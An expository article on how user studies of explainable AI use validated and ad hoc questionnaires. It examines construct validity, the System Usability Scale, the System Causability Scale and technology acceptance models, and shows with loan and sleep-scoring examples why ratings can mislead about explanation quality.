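# Validated questionnaires and ad hoc survey items in user studies of explainable AI

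## What it means for a questionnaire to be validated

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems and methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs or information about how the model works. An explanation can be a chart of the factors that counted most in a prediction, a note on what would have changed the outcome, or a similar case from the past. To find out whether explanations help, researchers run user studies in which they show people an AI system's decisions with some form of explanation, then record how participants perform and what they think. They mostly use questionnaires to find out what participants think. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 such studies and found only a few in which researchers had assessed understandability or usefulness by other means, such as interviews. Some of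 the questionnaires have a long record of testing, while research teams wrote others for a particular study.

### A mean of 4.1 out of 5

In one scenario from *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), an automated system rejects an unmarried man's online application for a $71,000 property loan. He has a degree, a good credit history and an income of $3,069 a month. The explanation lists, in alphabetical order, eleven factors that the system took into account, including his income and marital status, with his details beside each.

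In another version of the case, the AI only recommends the refusal and a bank employee signs it off. A researcher shows this case to 200 people, who rate the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating is 4.1, which does not by itself show that the explanation works. This example is constructed, but real studies contain very similar statements.

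The average alone doesn't show how the answers were distributed. An average of 4.1 from 200 people could mean that 180 chose 4 and 20 chose 5, or that 155 chose 5 and 45 chose 1. A bank would probably want to know about the 45 people who chose 1.

A score on an ad hoc item is hard to interpret because there are no scores from earlier studies to compare it with. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit, and had them rate "You understand the loan algorithm" from 1 to 7. People who got no explanation averaged 4.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Those who were told what loan amount or duration would have been approved averaged no higher, at 3.98, and those who saw a table of points for each factor averaged 4.9. Without the group that got no explanation, a reader could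 easily have taken 3.98 for a modest success.

The harder problem is that people may mean different things when they tick a 4, yet each 4 counts the same in the average. One person may have meant that the list was easy to read. Another may have noticed that the loan was large for the income and assumed that this was the reason, although the list doesn't show which factors counted against the applicant, or how much. A third may have thought the whole thing looked professional.

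### Constructs, items and scales

Understanding is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which gave the idea its standard form, described a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates in people and assumes their test performance reflects. The single statement in the loan example is an item, and a set of items whose answers the researcher combines into a score is a scale. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) notes that researchers can measure task performance directly, whereas they must first turn properties such as satisfaction and trust into items.

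Five constructs recur in XAI studies, and Mangold and colleagues drew working definitions of them from the studies they read. Understanding, which they call understandability, is how easy people find it to grasp how the system works. Satisfaction is people's general opinion of the system, or how content they are with its explanations. Usefulness is how much people think the system helps them with a task or, if the question is about the explanation, how much they think the explanation helps them understand the system. Transparency is how clear people find the link between the details that went into the model and the decision that came out. Trust is people's reliance on the system and its output being accurate, which researchers sometimes measure through behaviour as well as ratings.

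Nearly all of these definitions concern how things seem to the respondent. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, whereas tested understanding is how well they do on tasks that require it. The definitions are also similar to one another. Someone who sees clearly how income and loan size led to a refusal would presumably score high on both transparency and understanding, so data are needed to find out whether respondents tell the two apart.

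### Reliable and still wrong

Suppose the researcher in the loan example doesn't want to rely on one statement and writes five: "The explanation was clearly worded", "It was easy to read", "The language was plain", "The sentences made sense" and "I had no trouble following the text". People who agree with one of these will mostly agree with the rest, and if they come back a week later, they will give much the same answers. The scale is reliable, meaning its scores are largely free of random error across items and over time. The researcher adds up the answers, labels the total "understanding of the AI" and reports excellent reliability, but all five statements are about how readable the explanation was.

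But all five statements are about prose. A respondent can find the list of eleven factors perfectly readable and have no idea which of them led to the application's rejection. The researcher has built a good measure of readability but labeled it as something else. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the researcher's proposed interpretation of the scores.

Trying to make a scale more reliable can even make it less valid. Suppose the researcher had included a sixth statement, "I know which factor counted most against the applicant". Answers to it would have agreed poorly with answers to the other five, so a researcher who wanted a more consistent scale would have dropped it, although it was the only statement about the AI. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency (close agreement among the items of a scale) may lower validity. They counted it in a scale's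 favour only if the theory of the construct called for such agreement.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct, as the five readability items leave out everything about the AI's reasons. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. This variation can be consistent. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test on which scores depended strongly on how much a person preferred answering "probably true" to "certainly true", regardless of the question. Similarly, a respondent who agrees with most statements will do so again next week, and their stable, high scores will look like excellent understanding of loan algorithms even if they don't understand them.

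### Validated for what, and with whom

Test theory has long treated validity as a property of the inferences drawn from a questionnaire's scores, rather than of the questionnaire itself. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In the loan example, a researcher might infer from the 4.1 that respondents felt they understood, which needs evidence that they read the statement as intended. The researcher might also infer from the same score that respondents did understand, which needs some comparison with a test.

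John-Mathews found that people who saw the table of points rated their understanding higher than those who saw a chart of each factor's importance (4.9 against 4.45), but got slightly fewer of two test questions right (1.36 against 1.52). The published comparisons are only with the group that had no explanation, so the differences between these two groups may not be reliable. Still, someone choosing the explanation that people understand best would have picked the table based on the ratings and the chart based on the test.

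A researcher might go further and infer that the bank should put the explanation in its letters to customers, which would be a use of the score as well as an interpretation of it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition of validity in the joint standards of the three main American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement. That definition treats interpretation and use as one idea, in that evidence has to support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed purpose. Critics object that this conflates what a score means with what anyone should do with it. The disagreement matters less for XAI studies, because both sides would want more evidence than a score of 4.1 before the bank put the explanation in its letters.

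Messick argued that scores depend on who is answering and in what context as well as on the items, so whether scores mean the same thing in a different group always has to be tested. A scale that worked well when software engineers rated explanations of an image classifier might work quite differently with people who have just been refused a mortgage. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* uses the term "scope of validity" for the range of situations in which an instrument has been tested and calibrated.

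Validation is therefore a matter of degree. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, describes validity as "not all or none" and adds that later findings can strengthen or undermine existing validity. Cronbach and Meehl wanted test makers to state what interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. The phrase "we used a validated questionnaire" in a methods section provides none of this information. At most, it means that someone has published evidence supporting a particular interpretation of the scores for particular people and purposes. The reader still has to check whether the current study involves those people and purposes.

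### Where the items come from

In practice, researchers get their questions in four ways, and the evidence they inherit differs a good deal between them.

Researchers can use a validated scale unchanged. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications and used the six-item Need for Cognition Scale, a published questionnaire, to find out which of them enjoy effortful thinking. When a scale is reused this way, the existing evidence for it applies about as well as it ever does, provided the new respondents resemble those who provided that evidence.

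Researchers can adapt a scale by changing its wording, its length, its language or the object it rates. Mangold and colleagues describe a study that adapted the User Experience Questionnaire, an instrument for rating whole products, to measure how far an aid helped people decide when to trust an AI. Cronbach and Meehl held that even a new way of scoring or interpreting an old test needs fresh validation, and rating a new object is surely at least as big a change.

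Researchers can assemble a scale from items that other people wrote. According to Mangold and colleagues, Robert Hoffman's group built a trust scale for XAI this way, combining items from several established trust questionnaires. Taking items from validated questionnaires doesn't guarantee much about the combined scale, because the original evidence was about other sets of items. The new scale can still be validated later, and other researchers have since tested and revised Hoffman's scale.

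Researchers can also write new items for the study. Cau and Spano appear to have done this too, since they give no source for their closing statements, such as "The AI explanation provided was easy to understand". Assembled scales and new items both count as ad hoc until someone gathers separate evidence about what they measure. Ad hoc items aren't necessarily invalid. Cau and Spano also asked people whether they had any experience with approving loans, and a validation study would probably add little to such a plain question. The lack of evidence becomes a problem when a new item is meant to measure something nobody can observe.

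Real questionnaires mix these cases. The 2021 fairness study measured AI literacy partly with an item about feeling confident with AI, citing an earlier work, and partly with an item about understanding the term "artificial intelligence", with no citation. Reviewers also draw the lines in different places. Mangold and colleagues count a questionnaire as fully validated if all its questions are validated and the researchers have at most adapted them to the context, and as partially validated if only some are. This rule works for sorting papers, but it treats validation as a property that each question keeps when reused, and it does not distinguish unchanged scales from adapted ones.

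### What the respondent is rating

Every item pairs a property, such as "easy to understand", with an object. The object might be the explanation (the list of eleven factors), the AI model that produced the recommendation, or the whole application (the bank's website, including its forms and buttons). Mangold and colleagues similarly divide the system that people use into the explanation and the core system.

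The objects being rated are easy to mix up because the wording hardly changes between them. Cau and Spano kept them apart, with one statement each for the applicant's details, the information about the AI's prediction, and the explanation. On a five-point scale, the averages for ease of understanding were 3.72, 3.74 and 3.67. All three may have been about equally clear, or many people may have formed one overall impression and reported it three times, which averages alone can't rule out. Participants weren't ignoring the object altogether, though, because they found explanations that show what would have changed the outcome harder to understand than others.

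In *Explanation Navigator*, a study of credit-limit decisions, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave 316 people one of two types of chart explaining an AI's score. Some also had a chatbot that pointed out what they couldn't learn from the chart and supplied another explanation that filled the gap. Among people with a feature-importance chart, the chatbot raised the share of correct answers on a later test from 49.3% to 76.0%. Ratings of "this explanation is easy to understand", an item borrowed from earlier studies, did not differ significantly. Those ratings may still have been accurate, because people with and without the chatbot saw the same type of chart and may have found it equally easy to read. The chatbot had improved their grasp of the chart's limits, which no rating item covered.

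Another of their ratings did change. People whose chatbot only pointed out the gaps in the feature-importance chart, without filling them, gave the chart lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who had no chatbot, even though the chart was the same. So a rating of an explanation also partly measures the person who gives it and what that person has just learned to expect. Messick allowed scores to describe objects, including artistic products, as well as people, but a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the object has to show that the score doesn't mainly reflect the audience.

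The choice of what to evaluate also limits which established questionnaires are useful. Mangold and colleagues point out that the User Experience Questionnaire was made for entire products or systems, not for components such as explanations. The bank's website could rightly score very well on it even if the applicant still had no idea why the bank said no.

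## What the System Usability Scale can and cannot say about an explanation

The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements about how easy a system is to use. It appeals to XAI researchers because it is free, short and quick to score, and decades of use have produced a good deal of evidence about its scores. But that evidence concerns people's opinions of whole systems, such as a bank's loan website, and an explanation is usually one panel on a screen.

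### Where the ten items came from

John Brooke devised the SUS in the 1980s at Digital Equipment, a computer company whose customers tried out its office software in a laboratory. They worked through exercises for 20 minutes to an hour without help, and could be very frustrated by the end. Brooke (1995) explains in *SUS* that people in that state were unlikely to finish a questionnaire with more than 25 questions. The company needed a short questionnaire that was still reliable enough to show whether a new version of a product was better than the last.

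Brooke chose the scale's items from 50 candidate statements. Twenty colleagues, whose jobs ranged from secretary to systems programmer, used the statements to rate two programs. People already agreed that one program was really easy to use and that the other was almost impossible, even for highly skilled users. Brooke kept the statements that drew the most extreme answers, so they should be good at distinguishing an easy program from a nearly impossible one. The procedure did not test whether they can distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one.

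The odd-numbered items are favourable: the respondent would like to use the system frequently, found it easy to use, found its functions well integrated, thinks most people would learn it quickly, and felt confident using it. The even-numbered items are unfavourable: the system was unnecessarily complex, the respondent would need a technical person's support, the system was too inconsistent, it was cumbersome, and there was a lot to learn before using it. Brooke alternated the two kinds so that respondents would have to read each statement and think about whether they agreed.

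Respondents mark each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For odd-numbered items, the researcher subtracts 1 from the answer. For even-numbered items, the researcher subtracts the answer from 5. Each item then contributes between 0 and 4 points, with more always being better, and the researcher multiplies the sum by 2.5:

SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

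The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. Someone who gives every item the same rating gets exactly 50, whichever rating they choose. Brooke adds that scores for individual items are not meaningful on their own.

### The evidence behind a SUS score

Brooke's chapter contains little formal testing. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of scales, lists no test of reliability, validity or factor structure (how many underlying properties the items reflect) in the original chapter. Brooke reported that the chosen items correlated strongly with one another, with absolute values of 0.7 to 0.9. But these correlations came from 20 people rating two programs that Brooke had picked as extreme opposites, and almost any sensible items would probably correlate across programs that different.

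Later studies provided better evidence. In *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, Bangor, Kortum and Miller analysed 2,324 SUS questionnaires from 206 usability tests and found a reliability coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Lewis (2020), in *Perceived Usability*, puts the usual figure at around 0.92. Lewis also reports that SUS scores correlate at 0.75 with how likely people are to recommend a product and at 0.80 with their rating of the overall experience. These high correlations support reading a SUS score as an overall opinion of a product, but not as an opinion of one panel within it.

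Researchers have disagreed about whether the SUS measures one thing or two. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* recounts three independent analyses that grouped two items, on needing technical support and on having a lot to learn, separately from the other eight. Lewis and Jeff Sauro named this pair "learnability", but Lewis's 2020 slides describe the SUS as measuring a single thing. The possible split is relevant to XAI studies because an explanation often gives users something extra to learn.

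A SUS score can also be compared with scores from other studies, unlike the average of 4.1 in the loan example. Sauro and Lewis used the results of 446 usability studies and surveys to convert SUS scores into letter grades. In their table, which *How to use the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 2021* reproduces, 74.1 to 77.1 is a B and 65.0 to 71.0 is a C.

### Trying the items on an explanation

Lewis allows researchers to make reasonable replacements for the word "system". Some items still make sense with "explanation" in its place. People can find an explanation unnecessarily complex, feel that they would need a technical person to help them with it, or feel that they had a lot to learn before it made sense.

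Other items fit explanations poorly. The man whose $71,000 loan application failed sees his list of eleven factors once, so he has no reason to want to use it frequently, however good it is. The list also has no functions to integrate. Even ease of use, which is also central to technology acceptance questionnaires, is an odd thing to ask about a text that people mostly read.

A bigger problem is that some items change meaning when applied to an explanation, even though respondents can still answer them. Inconsistency in an office program might mean that the save button keeps moving, while in an explanation it might mean that income counted heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against a similar one. If the model does treat the two applicants differently, the explanation has exposed a fault in the model, but a respondent who reports the inconsistency lowers the explanation's score.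 The item on confidence is also ambiguous, because a loan officer may feel confident about which buttons to press or confident that the AI is right about the applicant.

Brooke instructs people who can't answer an item to mark the centre point. This is harmless if it happens occasionally. But if everyone who rates the list of factors did it for the items on frequent use and on functions, each of these items would contribute 2 points, or 5 after multiplication, regardless of the explanation's quality. Total scores could then range only from 10 to 90 instead of from 0 to 100. Researchers couldn't tell these marks from real neutral opinions in the data, and comparing the total with grades from 446 studies of products would make little sense.

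### An informative panel that costs five points

Suppose loan officers use the SUS, with its wording unchanged, to rate the bank's whole AI system. They give every favourable item a 4 and every unfavourable item a 2. Each item contributes 3 points, so the sum is 30 and the score is 75, a grade of B.

The bank then adds a panel showing how much each factor counted for or against the applicant. The officers find the system a bit more complex than before and feel they had more to learn before they could get going, so they answer 3 instead of 2 on both items. Each of these items now contributes 2 points, so the sum is 28 and the score falls to 70, a C.

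The officers may now understand the model much better, and perhaps can see when it has put too much weight on marital status. If this made them more confident, an extra point on the confidence item would recover 2.5 of the 5 lost points, but officers who have just discovered a model's faults could easily become less confident.

Suppose the bank had instead added the line "Our AI has carefully considered this application." Nobody would find this complex or have to learn anything from it, so the score would presumably stay at 75. Anyone choosing between the two designs by SUS score would pick this one, even though it explains nothing.

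This example is hypothetical, and real loan officers might react differently. It shows only that a SUS score can fall while understanding improves. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### The whole system gets the score

The officers' answers to the System Usability Scale cover the login page, the forms, the speed of the site and everything else they dealt with, so a good explanation panel on a bad website can get a low score. If the bank tests only one version, it can't tell how much of the score of 70 is due to the panel.

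An experiment solves part of this problem. If the researcher randomly assigns officers to use the website with or without the panel and keeps everything else the same, any reliable difference in scores is due to the panel. That difference still only measures how the panel affects people's opinion of the website. Mangold and colleagues, following an earlier review, distinguish between evaluating an explanation's quality and evaluating its contribution to the user experience. A SUS comparison can do the second. For example, a hospital could reasonably use the SUS to find out whether an explanation makes its software more annoying to work with.

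Comparing explanations across different systems is harder to defend. Brooke thought comparing the usability of systems with different purposes was a case of "comparing apples and oranges". An image classifier that scores 80 and a loan system that scores 70 differ in so many ways that readers can infer almost nothing about their explanations from the 10-point difference.

### Detail takes time

Informative explanations often take effort, and randomisation doesn't change that. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) measured this effort in eight professional sleep scorers, who looked for arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. In the "black box" condition, the scorers saw only the places the AI had marked. In the "white box" condition, they also saw how confident the AI was and which signals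 had counted towards each mark.

The explanations roughly doubled session time. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, the median session took 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. When they first scored a recording by hand and then used the AI to check their work, the median was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. Part of the increase came from the study's rules, which required scorers to engage properly with the explanations.

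The time spent seems to have had some benefit. In the checking sessions, scorers with explanations did about 30% better on a measure of agreement with the reference annotations, relative to the AI's own agreement with them. But those annotations came from the same dataset the AI was trained on, so closer agreement could partly mean that scorers had adopted the AI's scoring patterns. When the benchmark was a consensus of human scorers, help from the AI brought no average improvement, though Kraft and colleagues pooled the two conditions for this comparison.

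The scorers didn't rate the tool lower for doubling their working time, although the loan example assumed something like this would happen. They rated the AI's marks as easier to validate with explanations than without (8.8 against 7.8 out of 10). Offered three levels of detail, six preferred the medium level, two preferred the most detailed, and none preferred the brief version. So detail doesn't have to hurt ratings, at least among eight experts who had volunteered and had time to get used to it. A customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan may have less patience. On the SUS, complexity always lowers the score, so a researcher who sees a drop can't tell whether the extra complexity was worth having.

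### No item about reasons or accuracy

Respondents cannot use the SUS to report that an explanation was good. None of its ten items covers why the system produced an output, whether the reasons given were the real ones, or whether the output was correct. Brooke did not need such items because the programs at Digital Equipment were office tools, and users could generally see for themselves whether a letter had come out right.

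One of the eight sleep scorers, working alone on two of the recordings, missed 20 of the 76 arousals in the consensus and marked 156 that were not in it. After checking the same recordings with the AI, the scorer missed only one but made 236 marks that were not in the consensus. The scorer was delighted with the AI, saying that it had marked 95% of arousals correctly and that no other sleep system could match it. Kraft and colleagues took this as a sign of misplaced trust. The scorer could still have honestly given the system top marks on every SUS item, because accepting suggestions is easy.

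The System Usability Scale has no items about reasons or accuracy to reword, so a researcher who cares about either has to add other items or a test.

### Usability as a check on the comparison

There is still a good argument for including the SUS in an XAI study, because it helps detect usability problems that could be mistaken for effects of the explanations. Suppose people make better decisions with feature charts than with similar past cases, but the past cases were three clicks away in a slow menu. The menu could be the whole reason for the result. The SUS items suit this purpose because they are about the system, not the quality of the reasons.

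Kraft and colleagues used a usability questionnaire in much this way, though they chose AttrakDiff, in which people place a product between pairs of opposite adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "suspicious". It measures practical quality, two aspects of appeal beyond practical use, and general attractiveness. The scorers used it once, after training, to rate the web application. On a scale from 1 to 5 where low is good, they gave it 2.06 for practical quality and 1.57 for attractiveness.

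At the end of the study, participants answered separate questions about the AI's help on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher was better. Usefulness averaged 7.4 without explanations and 9.0 with them, and trust averaged 7.3 without and 8.8 with. AttrakDiff alone would have shown that people liked the application, but not whether the explanations added anything.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that the good AttrakDiff ratings remove basic usability as a confounder. The ratings do show that a very poor interface wasn't preventing people from benefiting from the AI. But they were collected only once, before the comparison began, so they can't show that the screens with and without explanations were equally usable. Despite the good averages, one scorer wrote that the many submenus made the application very complicated, and another wrote that the interface would need simplifying.

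It is better to have participants complete the System Usability Scale after each condition. If the scores are about equal, the interface is a less likely reason for any difference in performance. If they differ, the explanation itself may have lowered one of them. Adjusting the results statistically for usability would then remove some of the explanation's effect along with the effect of unrelated interface problems, such as a bad menu.

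The User Experience Questionnaire, whose adjective pairs cover qualities such as clarity, efficiency and novelty, has the same limitation as AttrakDiff and the SUS. Mangold and colleagues found that XAI user studies often neglect the parts of a system that explain it or make it transparent. Researchers who choose an established questionnaire about products can easily neglect these parts without noticing.

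### The System Causability Scale

An alternative is to keep the SUS format and write new items for it, as Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) did with the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. They define causability as how well an explanation helps a user in a particular setting reach a specified level of causal understanding, judged by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. These three components come from usability, and Brooke lists the same ones.

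Several of the ten items closely resemble SUS items. Respondents say whether they could understand the explanations without support, whether they found inconsistencies between the explanations, and whether most people would learn to understand them quickly. Other items are new and cover whether the data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail, whether the explanations helped the respondent understand causality, and whether they fitted the respondent's work and existing knowledge. The remaining items cover changing the level of detail, needing further references such as medical guidelines, and receiving the explanations in good time.

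The System Causability Scale addresses some of the problems described above. Most of its items are about explanations, and some are about causes. A system can also gain points for offering detail on demand. But Holzinger and colleagues intend the scale for an explanation, a process of explaining or a whole explanation interface, so what participants rate can still vary from study to study. The scale also has no item on whether the explanation is true to the model.

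"Causality" is also ambiguous here. High cholesterol helps cause heart disease, and a high cholesterol reading also raises a risk calculator's score. A doctor who agrees that an explanation helped with understanding causality could mean either relationship. What causes a disease can differ from what changes a model's output because, as Holzinger and colleagues point out, today's successful models typically rely on correlations. A model might use a factor that causes no disease, and a good explanation of that model would have to show that it does so.

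The System Causability Scale is simpler to score than the SUS. The researcher adds up the ten answers, each from 1 to 5, and divides by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, and someone who is neutral about everything gets 0.6, which looks like mild approval. Agreement always counts in favour of the explanation, even for the three items with a "not" in them, so a respondent who marks 5 for every item without reading gets the maximum score of 1.0. The same answers would score 50 out of 100 on the SUS, because Brooke alternated positive and negative statements to guard against careless answers.

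In the small pilot that came with the scale, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and cholesterol. The doctor gave six 5s, one 4 and three 3s, for a total of 43 out of 50, or a score of 0.86. If the scale started at zero, as the SUS does, the same answers would score about 0.83.

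The pilot shows that a doctor can complete the questionnaire and that a score can be calculated from the answers. It had only one respondent, so nobody can calculate how the items correlate, estimate reliability or check whether the ten items measure the same thing. It also covered only one tool, so it can't show whether a better explanation would get a higher score. Brooke's original study was small too, but it had 20 people, a pool of 50 items and two programs that were known to differ. Framingham is also a little strange as a test of a scale about explanations, since it is a classic risk model with a handful of familiar inputs. The doctor gave it a 5 for being able to change the level of detail on demand, and it is hard to know what that rating meant.

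Holzinger and colleagues call the rating an illustration and say they were working on an evaluation study, so they didn't present 0.86 as validation, and other researchers shouldn't cite it as such. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) remark that the designers of both the SUS and the System Causability Scale had brevity in mind "rather than absolute validity". This is fair to both original publications. Since then, thousands of people have filled in the SUS in studies of its reliability and structure, but none of that evidence applies to the System Causability Scale, which has ten different items about explanations. That scale needs its own evidence, and some of what exists concerns a later Italian version.

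## Technology acceptance models and the quality of explanations

Technology acceptance questionnaires are meant to predict whether people will use a system, whereas usability questionnaires record what people think of a system they have tried. The two best known acceptance questionnaires come from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) and the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). XAI researchers borrow items from both, and some have added explainability to the models as a further reason for using AI. The scores can show how willing people are to use a system, but a good explanation can make them more or less willing, depending on what it reveals.

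### Usefulness, ease of use and intention

TAM began as a doctoral thesis at MIT. Davis (1985) wanted to understand how a system's characteristics affect people's acceptance of it, and to give designers a practical test to run on a proposed system before introducing it.

The technology acceptance model starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that using a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would be free of effort. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis's *Technology Acceptance Model* (2023), these beliefs determine a person's intention to use the system, which predicts whether they accept it. The link from intention to behaviour comes from the theory of reasoned action, an older theory in social psychology.

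*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) contains six items on usefulness and six on ease of use. One of the usefulness items is "Using the system would improve my job performance". The ease-of-use items include "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me" and "My interaction with the system would be clear and understandable". Davis tested the items in two studies with a total of 152 users and four programs, and found reliabilities of 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use. Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with people's reported current use of a program and at 0.85 with their expected future use. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis suspected that ease of use affects use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

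All of these usage figures are, in effect, respondents' predictions of their own behaviour. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 users for 14 weeks. Intentions reported after a one-hour introduction correlated at 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, while intentions reported at the end of the period correlated at 0.63 with use. Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured actual use of an email system and concluded that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for it. Many XAI studies ask about intention after a single short session, so the 0.35 figure is probably more relevant to them.

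### Four predictors and four moderators

By 2003, researchers could choose between at least eight models of technology acceptance, with 32 constructs between them. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared the eight models in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, surveying 215 employees in four organisations three times over six months. Using the new software was voluntary for 119 of the employees and mandatory for 96. Venkatesh and colleagues then merged the models into UTAUT, which has four predictors.

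| Predictor | What the respondent believes | Sample item | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help me do my job better | "Using the system increases my productivity" | Intention |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | "Learning to operate the system is easy for me" | Intention |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system" | Intention |
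| Facilitating conditions | I have the resources and support to use it | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | Use |

UTAUT also has four moderators, which are characteristics of the person or situation that make a predictor's effect stronger or weaker. They are gender, age, experience with the system and whether use is voluntary. In the data, performance expectancy had its strongest effect among younger men. Effort expectancy had its strongest effect among older women who were new to the system. The effect of social influence was also strongest among older women, particularly early on and where use was compulsory. Facilitating conditions had their largest effect on use among older workers with more experience.

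For each predictor, Venkatesh and colleagues kept the four items that agreed best with the rest of their group. They acknowledged that choosing items this way could narrow what a scale covers, as dropping the sixth statement would have in the readability example. One of the four items they kept for performance expectancy is "If I use the system, I will increase my chances of getting a raise". They dropped a candidate item about working with the system being so complicated that it is hard to understand what is going on.

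### Reading the coefficients

Researchers usually test TAM with a regression, an equation that predicts one score from several others:

Intention = b₀ + b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use + error

The coefficient b₁ is how much higher intention is, on average, among people who score one unit higher on usefulness but the same on ease of use. UTAUT has more predictors in this equation and a second equation for behaviour:

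Use = c₀ + c₁ × intention + c₂ × facilitating conditions + error

Published coefficients are mostly standardised, so they are measured in standard deviations instead of points on the rating scale. In Venkatesh and colleagues' data, performance expectancy had a coefficient of 0.46 just after training, in the model without moderators. Given how widely the answers varied, each extra point of performance expectancy corresponds to roughly 0.6 points more intention. The coefficient for effort expectancy fell from 0.20 just after training to 0.08 in the next survey, too small to distinguish from zero, presumably because people had learned to use the software by then.

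Researchers also report R², the share of the variance in intention that the predictors explain. UTAUT is known for explaining about 70%, but that figure depends on the moderators. In the pooled data from all three surveys, adjusted for the number of predictors, the model explained 69% of the variance with the moderators' interactions and 27% without them. In a further sample of 133 employees from two other organisations, the figures were 70% and 30%. An XAI study that uses the four predictors without the moderators therefore can't assume that its model will explain 70%.

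These coefficients describe differences between people. The 0.46 means that employees who expected more from the software were keener to use it than colleagues who expected less. A redesign that raised everyone's expectations by one standard deviation would not necessarily raise intention by 0.46, because the keener employees may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The same caution applies when the predictor is how explainable people find an AI.

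### Why willingness to use a system is the wrong measure of its explanation

TAM and UTAUT items, like SUS items, are about the whole system. Even the item on "clear and understandable" interaction, which looks the most promising for XAI, would measure how clear a loan officer finds interacting with the software, not whether the officer understands why the model rejected an application.

A researcher could replace "the system" with "the explanation" in each item, but some of the results would be odd. The sleep scorers in the study by Kraft and colleagues would have to disagree that the explanations helped them accomplish tasks more quickly, even though they found the AI's help more useful when it came with explanations. The item about getting a raise would probably not suit explanations either.

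Researchers sometimes stretch acceptance and usability items much further than this. Azzini, Baroni and Celino (2025), in *Assessing human factors in AI adoption by employees*, assembled a workplace questionnaire from existing scales and matched each scale to principles in European AI guidelines and law. They matched the usefulness and ease-of-use items from TAM to principles that include fundamental rights and non-discrimination, and the SUS to transparency, including explainability. They reasonably wanted a questionnaire that covers many topics in a few minutes. But an employee can work faster with a system that discriminates, and the SUS has no item about the reasons for a system's output. High scores on these scales would be weak evidence that a company had met the principles matched to them.

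The outcome in both models is willingness to use the technology, which depends on more than understanding it. UTAUT includes social influence because bosses and colleagues affect that willingness. If a bank requires its loan officers to use an AI system, most of them will say they intend to use it next month, whatever its explanations are like. The evidence for the intention items supports using them to predict use, but it was not collected to test whether they measure explanation quality.

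Unlike most software features, such as a faster search function or a clearer menu, a good explanation can also reveal a reason not to use the system. If the bank's model puts heavy weight on marital status, an informative explanation will show this to the officers, and some of them should become less willing to rely on the model.

An informative explanation of a flawed system should lower users' willingness to use it mainly when they can't work around the flaw. Suppose the model is accurate for married applicants and unreliable for unmarried ones. An explanation that shows when marital status drove a recommendation would let officers overrule the system in those cases and use it in the rest. They might then reasonably be more willing to use it than before, when they couldn't tell the good recommendations from the bad. Whether or not users can work around the flaw, researchers can't judge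 the quality of an explanation from a rise or fall in willingness unless they also know how good the system is.

### An accurate system and an inaccurate one

The average rating can be very misleading. Suppose a bank tests two loan systems, one accurate and one inaccurate, with equal numbers of officers using each. The officers rate their intention to use their system from 1 to 7. Without explanations, they can't tell how good the systems are, and both systems average 5.0.

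The bank then tests an informative explanation, which is the panel of factors from the SUS example, and a persuasive one, which is the line "Our AI has carefully considered this application" followed by a reassuring paragraph.

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system | Average | Difference between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Informative explanation | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
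| Persuasive explanation | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Only the informative explanations helped officers tell the two systems apart, although the average made them look harmful and the persuasive explanations look very successful.

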